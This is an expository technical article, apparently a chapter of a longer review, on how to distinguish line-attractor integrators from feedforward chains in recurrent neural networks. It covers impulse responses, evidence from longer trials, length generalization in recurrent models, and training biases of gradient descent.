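In discrete time, a single unit with eigenvalue 1 − d keeps a fraction (1 − d)^T of a pulse after T steps, which is close to 1 − dT when d is much smaller than 1/T. With d = 0.00001 and T = 100, the fraction is still 0.999. The unit has no line of fixed points, because its activity eventually decays to zero, but on these trials it is about as hard to tell from a true line attractor as a good leaky chain is.

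A chain and a leaky unit that match during a short trial can differ greatly soon afterwards. After seven seconds, the hundred-stage chain has lost 0.04% of a pulse, and so has a single leaky unit with a time constant of about four and a half hours. At 13 seconds, the leaky unit still holds 99.9% of the pulse, while the chain holds 0.3%. An upper limit on the loss during a short trial therefore helps predict later loss in a leaky attractor, whose decay is exponential, but is nearly useless for predicting it in a chain.

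Most uses of the term "line attractor" in neuroscience have to allow for slow leaks, since no biological circuit has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. Grouping a slowly leaking circuit with the line attractor makes sense because both store the total in a self-sustaining pattern. *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* describes trained networks that keep memories on slow manifolds, regions of state space through which activity drifts slowly. These networks gradually forget, but they are considerably more robust to noise than networks that store memories at stable attractors.

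A trained integrator can also leak when it receives no input. *Population coding and self-organized ring attractors in recurrent neural networks* simulated a network whose output population started with localized bumps of activity and received no further input. The bumps lasted for an extended period before decaying to zero, and they decayed sooner when the network had no feedback from the output population to the input population. This "feedforward" version could still integrate to some degree, but each population kept its internal recurrent connections, so the result does not show that the network worked as a chain.

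Even if an observer detects a slow exponential decay, it does not have to come from imperfect feedback. Suppose every link in the leaky chain has weight g instead of 1. Each term in the earlier sum then gains a factor of g for every link crossed, and the impulse response becomes

h(t) = e^(−(1−g)t/τ) × P(Poisson variable with mean gt/τ is less than N)

While the probability stays near 1, only the exponential is visible. Its time constant is τ/(1 − g), the same as that of a line attractor whose eigenvalue is g instead of 1. A short trial can therefore show that an integrator is mistuned, but not which kind of integrator it is.

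### Noise inside the network

So far the only noise has been in the measurement. Noise within the network accumulates, and in principle it can distinguish the two mechanisms even when their average outputs are identical.

If every unit in the discrete five-unit chain receives independent noise with variance s² at every step, a disturbance in the first unit affects the total for five steps, but one in the last unit affects it for only one. Starting from zero, the variance of the total grows by 5s², then by 4s², 3s², 2s² and s², reaching 15s² after five steps. A five-unit line attractor that, like the two-unit example, passes on its whole total at every step keeps every disturbance to that total permanently, so its variance grows by 5s² each time and reaches 25s². An observer who knew that the noise was equal in all units could compare the two growth curves without running a longer trial.

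The difference in variance between the two networks depends mostly on that assumption. If the noise enters only with the input, each disturbance travels through the network just as a real input would, and the variance grows at the same rate in both networks until the earliest disturbances reach the end of the chain. An observer can therefore use the curves to identify the mechanism only if they already know where the noise enters.

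A fall in precision during a delay is even weaker evidence. *Fundamental bound on the persistence and capacity of short-term memory* cites several experiments in which people's recall got worse with longer delays, and derives memory limits that come from noise alone in networks with persistent activity. A line attractor does not correct disturbances along the line, so the stored value can wander without any leak or chain.

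### Unrolling a nonlinear network

Linear theory is of little use for networks with nonlinear units, but a general construction turns any recurrent network into a feedforward one. If the original network has n units and updates as s(t+1) = f(s(t), x(t)), the feedforward version has T layers, each a copy of all n units. Each layer's next state is f applied to the previous layer's current state and the current input. The first layer has no previous layer, so it always uses the original network's starting state instead. All layers start in that same state and receive the same inputs.

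After one step, every layer matches the original network. After two steps, every layer from the second onwards matches it, because each has taken a correct state from the layer before and applied the correct input. The last layer therefore gives the right output at every step up to T. After step T, its state depends only on the last T inputs. For the one-unit integrator, the recipe gives a chain of T units in which every unit receives the input and the readout uses only the last unit. This chain produces the same output as the plain chain from the previous section.

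Unrolling n units over T steps takes nT units. A 100-unit network unrolled over 50 steps needs 5,000 units, and the original's 10,000 recurrent weights appear 49 times, once between each pair of neighbouring layers. For noisy networks of binary units, He and colleagues prove a related result with n(T+1) units, including an extra layer for the starting state. Their input is the starting state, with nothing arriving during the trial, and the match holds for the state at the chosen horizon.

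A limit on size rules out many such twins. A 100-unit network is too small to hold the unrolled copy of another 100-unit network, even over two steps. On 50-step trials, it can hold the copy of a network with at most two units. Adding is an unusually easy case because one unit can do it, so the unrolled copy needs only 50 units.

Shared weights are a constraint only if the sharing is between units. Engineers often give all the layers of an unrolled network the same weights, and the recipe above already does this. But if every unit must have the same pattern of connections to its neighbours, as in a ring where connection strength depends only on the distance between units, the network cannot have a first or last layer. In the linear case, the matrix of such a ring is normal, so it cannot contain a hidden feedforward chain either.

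Unrolling uses more units than necessary when only the final response matters and an approximation is enough. Muir (2017), in *Feed-forward approximations to dynamic recurrent network architectures*, trained two-layer networks to reproduce the state in which a recurrent network settles under a constant input. For a 40-unit ring model, Muir used two layers of 40 units, whereas unrolling the ring over 100 steps would take 4,000 units. In the two-unit examples, most errors occurred near the threshold at which a unit becomes active, and errors grew slowly for inputs outside the training range. These results do not show a match over the course of a trial, because the two-layer networks had no dynamics and never had to remember an input that had ended.

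### Nonlinear networks can do it with two units

A linear network needs at least T units to integrate exactly for T steps and then fail, but a nonlinear network can do this with two. One unit is a timer that rises by 1 at each step until it reaches T and then stays there. The other holds the running total, adding each new input while the timer is below T and resetting to zero once it reaches T.

Starting from zero, this two-unit network integrates perfectly for T steps, however large T is, and loses the total on the next step. Without input, its only fixed point is the state in which the timer has run out and the total is zero. The earlier test, in which N + 1 correct outputs prove that an N-unit network integrates for ever, therefore fails for nonlinear networks.

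The total in this network sustains itself through feedback while the timer runs, so the network is not a feedforward chain. It works more like a line attractor that lasts only until the timer runs out. A list of possible mechanisms for a nonlinear network therefore has to include more than the two that dominate the linear theory, and a network with no permanent line of fixed points does not necessarily pass activity along a sequence.

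In continuous time, whether a nonlinear network can hold a value exactly and then lose it depends on its units' response function. If that function is analytic, like the tanh common in trained networks, the activity after a pulse is also analytic in time, so an output that stays exactly constant for even a short interval without input stays constant until the next input. This argument does not apply to rectified units, which are silent below a threshold and respond linearly above it, because their response function has a kink at the threshold. In a network of rectified units, a slow timer can cross the threshold and start erasing a value that had been exactly constant until then.

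### Two noisy networks with the same output

He and colleagues give a small example of two noisy nonlinear networks that are behaviourally equivalent. One is a recurrent network of four binary units. Each unit is meant to fire when an odd number of the other three were active on the previous step, and the four units follow this rule with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The other is a feedforward chain of four units, in which the first fires at random and each later unit copies the one before it with probability 0.697.

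The input is the starting state of unit 1, and the output is the state two steps later of unit 1 in the recurrent network or unit 3 in the chain. Over two rounds of the odd-number rule in the recurrent network, the starting states of the other three units each enter the result twice and cancel, leaving only the input, which enters three times. After allowing for errors, the output equals the input with probability 0.578 in both networks, from each of the 16 starting states. Setting the input and reading the output at this delay therefore cannot distinguish the networks, however many trials are run.

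He and colleagues describe the recurrent network as integrated and the chain as not in the sense of integrated information, which is unrelated to summing inputs over time. Integrated information measures how much of its influence on its own past and future states a network loses when it is cut in the least damaging way. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits and the chain has none. Neither is an integrator in the sense used here, since both only pass on a noisy copy of one binary input.

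The equivalence is also narrower than the one between the discrete chain and the integrator, which covers every output up to the horizon. When He and colleagues compared unit 1 of the recurrent network with the chain's second unit after one step, the probability of an output differed by as much as 0.477. When they compared it with the chain's fourth unit after three steps, the largest difference was 0.074. Reading the output at another delay can therefore distinguish the two networks without access to their internals.

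The match fails at the original delay if the experimenter can record inside the networks. With a sensor that gives wrong readings 10% of the time, recording a single interior unit yields odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the recurrent network after about 17 trials on average, and recording all four units takes about four. These numbers apply to a choice between two fully specified networks. An experimenter who must rule out every feedforward network of some size has to rule out the closest one, which may be much harder to distinguish from the recurrent network than this chain is.

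## What do longer delays reveal, and what can no delay reveal?

When a trial lasts longer than the chain can hold an input, the two mechanisms give different outputs, because the line attractor still holds the whole sum while the chain has lost its oldest inputs. If a network forgets on a longer trial, it is not a perfect integrator, though the cause need not be a chain. If it does not forget, the trial rules out only chains too short to hold an input until the end. Even perfect integration forever would not fully determine the mechanism, because some of the activity inside the network can have no effect on the output.

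### The sliding window

The output of an N-stage chain is the sum of the last N inputs, a window that slides forward with time. At each step the newest input enters the window and the input from N steps earlier leaves it:

y(t+1) = y(t) + x(t) − x(t−N)

An integrator follows the same rule without the last term, so its output stays constant during a silent delay, while the chain's output changes whenever an old input drops off the end. The table compares an integrator with a five-unit chain on the inputs 2, −1 and 3, followed by silence.

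| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Chain | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

From step 6 onwards, the chain's output falls by 2, rises by 1 and then falls by 3, which are the original inputs with their signs reversed. A simple leak would shrink the total smoothly and could not produce the rise at step 7.

The window is harder to notice when inputs keep arriving. Suppose the inputs are independent, with mean zero and equal variance. On trials twice as long as the chain, the chain's output has a correlation of 0.71 with the true total. If the inputs are also normally distributed and the task is only to report whether the total is positive, the chain is right 75% of the time. An experimenter who counted that as success would miss that half of the inputs had no effect on the answer.

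Averaging the score over a whole trial can also hide the loss. A hundred-stage chain makes no error on the first 100 steps of a 110-step trial, so its average looks good. *Learning Discrete Successor Transitions in Continuous Attractor Networks* (Brownell, 2026) describes a related problem in networks trained to move from one stored digit to the next and stay there. With 40-step tests, a brief burst of activity at the right place was enough for a high score. Lengthening the tests to 120 steps did not fix this on its own; Brownell also had to leave out the first eight steps and score only the late part of each trial. One type of network, arranged along a folded line, scored 100% under the short test and 88% under the long one. Brownell tuned the networks separately for each test, so these scores don't compare the same weights at two delays, and the remaining errors came mostly from gaps in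 the folded layout. The advice to score the end of the trial still applies to integrators.

### A pulse, then silence

The simplest way to find the window is to record the impulse response by giving a single pulse at the start of a trial. With no later input to hide the loss, the total that the network must hold also stays the same however long the delay lasts. The response drops in one step for a discrete chain, falls along an S-shaped curve for a chain of leaky units, and decays exponentially for a single leaky unit, so its shape helps distinguish these networks.

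A series of k equal pulses makes a more sensitive test than a single pulse. Once the chain has lost all k pulses, its error is k times as large, so each reading provides k² times as much evidence. However, using several pulses makes the estimate of when the memory ran out less precise, and is more likely to drive the units beyond their working range.

If the experimenter cannot control the inputs, regression can recover the same information. When the final output is regressed on the input at each lag over many trials, the coefficient for the input k steps back estimates h_k. A perfect integrator gives 1 at every lag, while an N-stage chain gives 1 up to lag N and 0 beyond it. If there are only a few lags and the inputs have the same variance as the output noise, 100 trials are enough to estimate each coefficient to within about 0.1.

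The regression can separate the lags only if the inputs at different steps vary independently. If the input is constant during each trial, a five-unit chain produces five-sixths of the correct total over six steps, as would an integrator that scaled every input by five-sixths.

In *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks*, White, Lee and Sompolinsky (2008) gave networks white inputs, fitted a separate readout for each lag, and calculated how well it could reconstruct the input from that many steps ago, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without noise, an N-unit chain scores 1 for each of the last N inputs and 0 for anything older. Noise inside the network lowers the scores but doesn't move the cutoff. In networks whose connections rotate the activity and shrink it slightly at each step, the scores fall gradually with lag, and inputs more than N steps old interfere with recent ones.

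White and colleagues also proved that, without noise, the scores of any stable N-unit linear network add up to N across all lags. For example, a single unit that keeps 0.99 of its activity per step has a total score of 1, but its score at any one lag is below 0.02. It can hardly reconstruct any individual input, yet it is a good integrator over short trials, which shows that remembering a sum has little in common with remembering the inputs. Regressing the network's actual output on the inputs is therefore a better way to find out which inputs an integrator has kept in its total than fitting new readouts.

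### How much evidence a longer trial carries

Suppose the inputs are white with variance v, and the observer reads the output once, at the end of a T-step trial, with normally distributed noise of variance σ². If T is greater than N, the integrator's output contains T − N old inputs that the chain's output lacks. Their sum, Δ, has variance (T − N)v. A reading carries Δ²/(2σ²) units of evidence on average, so a trial carries

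(T − N)v / (2σ²)

Evidence is measured here in nats, the natural logarithm of the odds, so 3 nats correspond to odds of about 20 to 1. When v = σ² and trials are one step longer than the chain, each trial provides half a nat of evidence, and six trials give expected odds of 20 to 1. If trials are no longer than the chain (T ≤ N), Δ and the information distance D* are both zero, so no number of trials can distinguish the models.

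An observer needs six trials on average but will quite often need more, because with normally distributed inputs the evidence from six trials has a mean of 3 nats and a standard deviation of 3 nats. Longer trials help more than extra repetitions at T = N + 1. A trial that runs ten steps beyond the end of the chain provides 5 nats. Reading the output at every step adds more evidence if the noise in the readings is independent.

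The response of a chain of leaky units doesn't end abruptly, but longer delays still make the chain much easier to tell from an attractor integrator. With the same pulse and noise as before, telling the hundred-stage leaky chain apart takes about 81,000 trials at a delay of seven seconds, about 50 at eight, and usually only one at nine.

Many decision experiments record only a choice between two options, which gives less evidence than the total behind it. Suppose each network outputs "yes" when its noisy total is above zero, and the chain has lost an input of size σ. Reading the total directly would give 0.5 nats of evidence. If the other inputs cancel, the yes-or-no answer gives 0.26 nats, because the lost input would have raised the probability of "yes" from 50% to 84%. If the other inputs add up to 3σ, both networks almost always output "yes" and the evidence drops to 0.0012 nats. With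 a hundred-stage chain and v = σ², the other inputs typically add up to about 10σ, positive or negative, so most trials give almost no evidence.

A pulse followed by silence avoids much of this loss. If the pulse is large compared with the noise, an integrator gets its sign right every time, while a chain that has lost the pulse is right half the time. Each correct answer therefore favours the integrator by 2 to 1, and five in a row favour it by 32 to 1. A single wrong answer is strong evidence against the integrator. The pulses should be positive on some trials and negative on others, since a network that always answered "positive" could otherwise pass.

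### What success and failure rule out

A perfect integrator never loses a pulse, so one clear loss, at any delay, shows that the network is not a perfect integrator. A network that keeps every pulse could still be a feedforward chain, but the chain would need at least as many stages as the trial has steps.

How strongly a success at a longer delay favours an integrator over a chain depends on which chain lengths seemed plausible beforehand. Suppose a linear network of 100 units has integrated perfectly on 50-step trials. If it is a pure chain, it could have anywhere from 50 to 100 stages. If all 51 lengths seem equally likely, perfect output at 75 steps rules out all but 26 of them and so favours the integrator by only about 2 to 1. If the output is still perfect at step 101, the N + 1 bound, which applies to linear networks and noise-free readings, rules out everything except a perfect integrator.

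In practice, too, success at one length is a poor guide to success at longer ones. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, trained networks to follow five coloured balls through 2 to 10 swaps. The networks were recurrent Transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly to the whole sequence. After training, they tracked all five balls correctly on 100% of new sequences of the same lengths and 90.6% of sequences with 11 to 19 swaps, but only 4.6% with 20 to 40 swaps and 0.1% with 40 to 80. A larger version reached 35.1% at 20 to 40 swaps but still failed on the longest sequences. Tests that stopped at 19 swaps would have missed these failures. The failures are not evidence of a chain, because these networks are not integrators and their loops run over layers of computation instead of time.

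### Other reasons for failing on long trials

A network can also fail on long trials because its units saturate, meaning their activity reaches a ceiling. With white inputs, the typical size of the total doubles when the trial becomes four times as long, so the total on a long trial may be too large for the units to represent, even if the network has retained all its input. A pulse followed by silence separates the effect of time from that of size, because the total stays fixed as the delay grows.

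Saturation limits chains as well. Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky showed that a network of N neurons has a memory capacity of at most N, or at most √N if the neurons saturate. For 10,000 neurons, saturation lowers the limit from 10,000 to 100. To reach the higher limit, a network needs a hidden chain that keeps amplifying its input as it passes along, which saturation prevents. A chain can still reach √N by spreading the signal over more and more neurons at later stages, which avoids saturation. A nonlinear chain may therefore start to forget much earlier than its number of units suggests.

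Drift is another cause. In *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) trained networks of 64 to 256 units to integrate angular velocity into a heading, or to remember the position of a target on a circle. The networks stored the angle on a ring of states along which activity moved slowly. Most often the ring contained several stable fixed points, and the stored angle drifted to the nearest one. With eight evenly spaced stable points and boundaries halfway between them, for instance, the angle can drift by at most 22.5 degrees. In other networks the activity never settled, and the error could eventually reach 180 degrees.

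Over the 256 steps used in training, the average error from drift cannot exceed the maximum drift speed multiplied by the elapsed time. Networks with different numbers of fixed points could therefore perform equally well over 256 steps but very differently after longer delays. Ságodi and colleagues note that finite tasks also leave it unclear whether animals have learned the intended computation or only an approximation that lasts long enough. The final output distinguishes drift towards fixed points from a chain, because drift leaves the output at one of a few values that depend on the input, whereas a chain's output returns to zero after any input.

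### States that training never reached

A network may also still hold the information while its readout gives the wrong output. Suppose an eight-stage chain is trained only on five-step trials. Stages 6 to 8 are never active during training, so their readout weights don't affect the error and keep their random initial values. On a longer trial, the pulse reaches stage 6, and that stage's random weight sets the output. This looks like forgetting, but the pulse is still in the network, and a corrected readout would recover it for another three steps.

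Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, propose a general version of this explanation. They studied recurrent language models such as Mamba-2, which update a state much as a linear network does, except that the update depends on the current input. Many of these models predict text well up to their training length and then deteriorate. Their unexplored-states hypothesis is that long inputs drive the state into regions that short training sequences never reached, and that a model trained for long enough overfits to the states it has seen.

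Several observations fit this. In a 130-million-parameter Mamba-2 model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), the spread of the state's values almost doubled between token 2,048 and token 8,192. Models trained on longer sequences performed better on sequences beyond their training length. An 85-million-parameter model began to fail only after training on more than 7.5 times as much text as a standard rule recommends for its size.

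Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also measured how much a prediction changes when the earliest tokens are removed from the text. The models that failed on long texts depended too heavily on those tokens. A chain has the opposite fault, since the earliest inputs no longer affect its output at all. They note that a model using only a sliding window as long as its training sequences would do reasonably well, because it would never face an unfamiliar length. That works for predicting text, where recent words matter most, but not for adding numbers, because the window drops the oldest ones from the total. Good performance on long inputs is evidence of long memory only if the task depends on the old inputs.

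To test the hypothesis, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained existing Mamba-2 models for another 100 steps, about 0.02% of the original training, using four ways of choosing the state at the start of each sequence.

| Starting state | Result after 100 further steps |
|---|---|
| Random noise | Slight improvement in the 370-million-parameter model, none in the two larger ones |
| Noise matched to the mean and variance of real final states | Large improvement in the 370- and 780-million-parameter models, failure in the 1.3-billion one |
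| Final state of an unrelated sequence | All models handled 32,000 tokens |
| Final state of the preceding part of the same text | All models handled 32,000 tokens |

After 500 more training steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on 2,000-token sequences handled 128,000 tokens. Starting from the final state of an unrelated sequence worked about as well as continuing the same sequence, which suggests that exposure to realistic states matters more than training on long texts. Unrelated final states also helped beyond next-word prediction, raising accuracy from 27% to 47% when models trained to copy sequences of 50 to 100 tokens had to copy 300.

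These experiments show that exposure to realistic states is enough to repair the models, but they are weaker evidence about what the original models were doing, because the repair changes the weights. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu report that after training with unrelated final states, the state's distribution barely changed beyond the training length, and they attribute this to a modified update mechanism. A long trial with a repaired model therefore tests a different network. The same would apply to an integrator. In the five-unit chain, changing only the closing weight from 0 to 1 turns a network that forgets after five steps into one that never forgets, so even brief further training could create the ability the experimenter wanted to detect.

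An experimenter can look for unexplored states without changing any weights by comparing two trials that have the same long run of inputs, except that one has an extra late pulse. The difference between their outputs shows how the network responds to a new input in a state that long trials produce. If the difference is wrong from the first step, an unfamiliar or saturated state is a likely cause. In a chain, the difference is correct for N steps and then disappears, however long the trial had lasted before the pulse.

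### What no trial length can show

With a closing weight of e = 1, the five-unit chain becomes a ring whose output always matches the one-unit integrator's if both start from zero. But after a pulse, activity circulates around the ring indefinitely, so a recording of any one unit would show a pulse every fifth step.

Circulating memory also occurs in trained networks. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025), a study of about 80,000 networks trained to remember a cue during a delay, describes limit cycles as one of two mechanisms for doing so. A limit cycle is a closed loop of states that attracts nearby activity. The linear ring does not attract nearby activity, so a disturbed state circulates in its disturbed form.

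Inputs at the right times can put any pattern of activity into the ring's five units, but the output depends only on the sum of their activity, and the other four dimensions of the ring's state do not affect the output at any delay. Tether cites a theorem by Kalman showing that, in all such cases, input-output behaviour reveals only the part of a system that the input can control and that affects the output.

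These hidden dimensions can determine whether a network is an attractor. For example, in a network of two units, each unit's activity at the next step could be 1 − a times its own current activity plus a times the other's. The readout is the sum of the two activities, so after a pulse of size 1 it stays at 1 forever, whatever the value of a. The difference between the activities doesn't affect the readout, and it is multiplied by 1 − 2a at each step. If the pulse enters unit 1, the activities are as follows.

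| a | Activity of the two units at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Difference between the units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (1, 0), (0.75, 0.25), (0.625, 0.375) | Halves at each step |
| 0 | (1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) | Stays the same |
| 1 | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) | Reverses at each step |
| −0.5 | (1, 0), (1.5, −0.5), (2.5, −1.5) | Doubles at each step |

Only a = 0.25 gives a line attractor. With a = 1 the network is a two-unit ring, and with a = −0.5 the units' activities grow without limit in opposite directions while their sum stays correct. In a real network, saturation or rounding errors would soon reveal that growth, so long trials have some practical value. But they cannot show whether a hidden difference between the units' activities decays, as it must in an attractor, or persists without growing.

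Removing the hidden dimensions does not make the mechanism unique, because the choice of coordinates remains. Tether states the rule for networks with the smallest possible number of state variables: two of them have the same input-output behaviour exactly when a change of coordinates turns one into the other. Such a change can turn a symmetric network into a partly feedforward one. Take the version of the two-unit line attractor that uses only unit 1 for input and output, with the impulse response 2, 1.5, 1.25 and so on. A network with

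A = [1 1; 0 0.5]

input weights (3, −1) and readout weights (1, 1) produces exactly the same numbers for ever. In this network, unit 2 drives unit 1 and receives nothing back, so its matrix is non-normal, whereas the original's is symmetric. Both have a line of fixed points that attracts nearby states, but no experiment on their outputs, however long, can show which of them contains the one-way connection.

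## Which mechanism does training tend to choose?

Networks trained to integrate usually end up with a line attractor, or something close to one, even when a feedforward chain could fit the training data just as well. Most training methods are versions of gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Gradient descent tends to reach some solutions and not others that fit equally well, a tendency called implicit bias. This bias depends on the initial weights, the task and the learning rate (the size of each change), so it is good evidence about a particular network's mechanism only if that network was trained in a similar way.

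### Fitting short sequences and extrapolating to long ones

The theory began with a task easier than integration. In the temporal extrapolation paper mentioned earlier, Cohen-Karlik and colleagues studied linear "student" networks that learn to copy a "teacher" whose output depends only on the latest input. A student can fit every training sequence and still fail on longer ones. One such student is a ring of units in which unit 1 both receives the input and drives the output. A pulse produces the correct output at once, then travels round the ring and produces an unwanted second output when it returns to unit 1. If the ring has at least as many units as the training sequences have steps, the second output always comes after the sequence has ended, so it doesn't count as a training error.

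Gradient descent does not end at this ring if it starts with a symmetric matrix A and input weights equal to the readout weights (B = Cᵀ). Every training step preserves both properties. A perfect fit to sequences of three or more steps requires C A² B = 0. In such a network, C A² B is the squared length of A B, so A B = 0 and every input vanishes one step later, whatever the sequence length. In experiments, students that started without the symmetry also extrapolated, and they often became symmetric during training.

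Cohen-Karlik, Menuhin-Gruman and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Low Dimensional State Spaces with Overparameterized Recurrent Neural Nets*, extended the theory to teachers with memory. If the inputs are white noise, the student's expected squared error at the end of a T-step sequence is

L = (h_1 − g_1)² + (h_2 − g_2)² + … + (h_T − g_T)²

where h is the student's impulse response and g is the teacher's. Like the five-unit networks discussed earlier, a student with more than T units can fit every T-step sequence and still make arbitrarily large errors soon afterwards. If trained students extrapolate anyway, the cause must be the training procedure.

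The main theorem covers teachers and students that are symmetric and balanced (A = Aᵀ and B = Cᵀ). Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If T is greater than 2m, where m is the teacher's order, and training reaches zero error, the student's impulse response equals the teacher's at all times, no matter how many units the student has.

### The moment argument for an integrator

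For an integrator, m = 1, and the proof takes one line. A symmetric matrix has orthogonal eigenvectors, so the input splits into separate patterns, each multiplied by its own eigenvalue λ_i at every step. Because the network is balanced, the readout weights each pattern exactly as the input does. The contribution of pattern i is therefore a squared number p_i, which cannot be negative, times a power of λ_i:

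h_1 = Σ p_i,  h_2 = Σ p_i λ_i,  h_3 = Σ p_i λ_i²

If h_1 = 1, the p_i add up to 1 and behave like probabilities. Then h_2 is the mean of the eigenvalues (their first moment) and h_3 is the mean of their squares (their second moment). An integrator has h_2 = h_3 = 1, so the variance of the eigenvalues is

h_3 − h_2² = 1 − 1 = 0

Every pattern that contributes to the output must have an eigenvalue of exactly 1, and the network integrates forever.

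Three-step trials are thus enough for a symmetric, balanced network of any size, whereas an arbitrary linear network of 100 units needs 101 steps. Two steps are too few even in the symmetric case, because two equally weighted patterns with eigenvalues of 0.5 and 1.5 give 1 at the first two steps and 1.25 at the third.

The theorem assumes symmetric connections, which rules out feedforward chains before training begins. A chain's connections run one way, and no symmetric, balanced network can produce a chain's impulse response of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. The theorem therefore does not show that gradient descent prefers attractors to chains. The proof uses gradient flow only to keep a balanced network balanced.

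Balance is an easier assumption to defend than symmetry. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues prove that gradient flow from small random weights tends to make a network approximately balanced, because the difference between B and Cᵀ shrinks exponentially early in training while their sum grows.

The theorem also leaves two gaps for integrators. First, it does not constrain hidden patterns (those with p_i = 0), so the line of fixed points need not attract nearby states. Second, real training never reaches exactly zero error. For example, a balanced network could give 99.9% of the weight to a pattern with eigenvalue 1 and 0.1% to a pattern with eigenvalue 1.2. Its impulse response begins 1, 1.0002, 1.00044, which fits three-step trials almost perfectly, but it reaches 2.47 by step 41.

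Cohen-Karlik and colleagues prove that a small enough training error guarantees a small error up to any chosen length. But for an integrator, their proof requires a training error of the order of 10^−40 to keep errors in the first 11 values of the impulse response below 0.1. Much larger training errors may be good enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

### What happens without symmetry

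In experiments that met the theorem's assumptions, 40-unit students learned from a teacher with five state variables. They extrapolated well when the training sequences had more than ten steps and poorly when they had fewer, as the theory predicts. Students with 100 and 200 units behaved the same way.

Another experiment dropped the assumptions. The teacher was a ten-step delay line, a feedforward chain that outputs each input after a delay. The 50-unit students had unrestricted matrices, started from small random weights, and were trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent. They extrapolated well when the training sequences had more than about 20 steps, again twice the teacher's order. A symmetric, balanced network could not have learned this task. The delay line's response to a pulse starts at zero, so matching it requires h_1 = Σ p_i = 0, which forces every p_i to be zero and leaves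 the network with no output.

Gradient descent can therefore learn a chain when the task requires one. Training in these experiments favoured solutions with few state variables, and whether such a solution is an attractor depends on the task. As the discussion of minimal realizations showed, a perfect integrator needs only one self-sustaining pattern, while a delay line needs a chain.

Nonlinear networks behaved similarly, but needed longer training sequences. The teacher and students were gated recurrent units, which learn when to keep and when to overwrite their state. With ten state variables in the teacher and 100 in each student, students began to extrapolate when trained on sequences of about 40 steps. A student trained on 30-step sequences followed the teacher for 30 steps and then diverged, while one trained on 60-step sequences kept following it.

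Earlier theoretical work by Emami and colleagues on infinitely wide linear networks pointed to a bias towards short-term memory. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues see no contradiction, because that work assumed a teacher whose memory fades exponentially. With such a teacher, a solution with few state variables also has a short memory.

### How one eigenvalue grows during training

In *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025) placed no symmetry restriction on the matrix and worked out how the weights change during training. Their networks run in continuous time and receive white noise. The target is a leaky integrator whose response to a pulse is e^(−c*t), with time measured in units of τ, the time constant of a single unit. With c* = 0.2, the target's time constant is 5τ. A perfect integrator has c* = 0.

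The eigenvalues of the random initial matrix fill a disc around zero whose radius, σ, measures the size of the initial weights. If σ is small, every pattern decays almost as fast as the activity of an isolated unit. At the start of training, the input and readout weights each grow in proportion to the other, so the network becomes approximately balanced and both sets line up along one shared pattern. The recurrent weights also grow in a way that makes this pattern excite itself. One eigenvalue leaves the disc and moves towards 1, while the others stay almost where they were.

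From then on, two numbers describe the network: the strength u of the input and readout weights along the shared pattern, and the pattern's leak c, which is 1 minus its eigenvalue. The response to a pulse is u² e^(−ct), and the error is

L = u⁴/(2c) − 2u²/(c + c*) + 1/(2c*)

With s for training time, the two numbers change as follows:

dc/ds = u² [u²/(2c²) − 2/(c + c*)²]

du/ds = −u [u²/c − 2/(c + c*)]

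Both changes are zero when c = c* and u = 1, and so is the error. Training shrinks small deviations from this point. The trained network has one slow pattern among fast-decaying ones, and Bordelon and colleagues call this a detuned line attractor.

The equations also explain why the memory often appears suddenly. In a simplified version with u held at 1 and c* approaching zero, the leak c obeys dc/ds = −3/(2c²), so it shrinks faster as it gets smaller. After 90% of the training needed to remove it, the leak is still 46% of its initial size.

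Bordelon and colleagues show that a feedforward chain of 50 units could reach an error below 10^−16 on the task with c* = 0.2, so accuracy doesn't explain why training arrives at the slow pattern. They attribute the slow pattern to the bias of gradient descent from small initial weights. Their result is stronger evidence for a bias against chains than the moment argument, because here the network could have become a chain.

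### Where trial length comes in

This theory calculates the error over infinitely long trials. The simulations mostly used trials of 30τ, by which time a target with c* = 0.2 has decayed to 0.25% of its initial value. The theory therefore does not cover the case of most interest here, in which the target is a perfect integrator but the training trials are short.

The description in terms of u and c still gives an estimate for that case, provided training again produces a single slow pattern. If u compensates for as much of the leak as it can, the mean squared error in the pulse response on trials of length T is about c²T²/12. If trials last 5τ and training stops when this error reaches one in a million, the leak's time constant is about 1,400τ. For units with a τ of 100 milliseconds, half-second trials would produce a memory that lasts more than two minutes.

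Such a network would lose only about 3% of a pulse on trials ten times as long as those used in training, while a chain just long enough for the training trials would lose all of it. Training on short trials constrains the leak less tightly, but does not by itself turn a slow pattern into a chain.

### Large initial weights can hide a chain

With large initial weights, training can leave the eigenvalues visibly unchanged, as it did when Bordelon and colleagues trained a network with σ = 0.98 on a target with c* = 0.3. They call this lazy learning, in which the weights change very little and the output combines activity patterns that the random network could already produce.

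These patterns form a feedforward chain, according to a formula that Bordelon and colleagues derive for very large random networks. The patterns are at right angles to each other, and each is weaker than the one before by a factor of σ. After a pulse, the strength of the pattern n links down the line is proportional to

σⁿ e^(−t) tⁿ/n!

Apart from the factor σⁿ, this is the response of a stage in the chain of leaky units described earlier. A very large random network is therefore functionally feedforward before training, and in the lazy regime, training mostly determines how much each stage contributes to the output.

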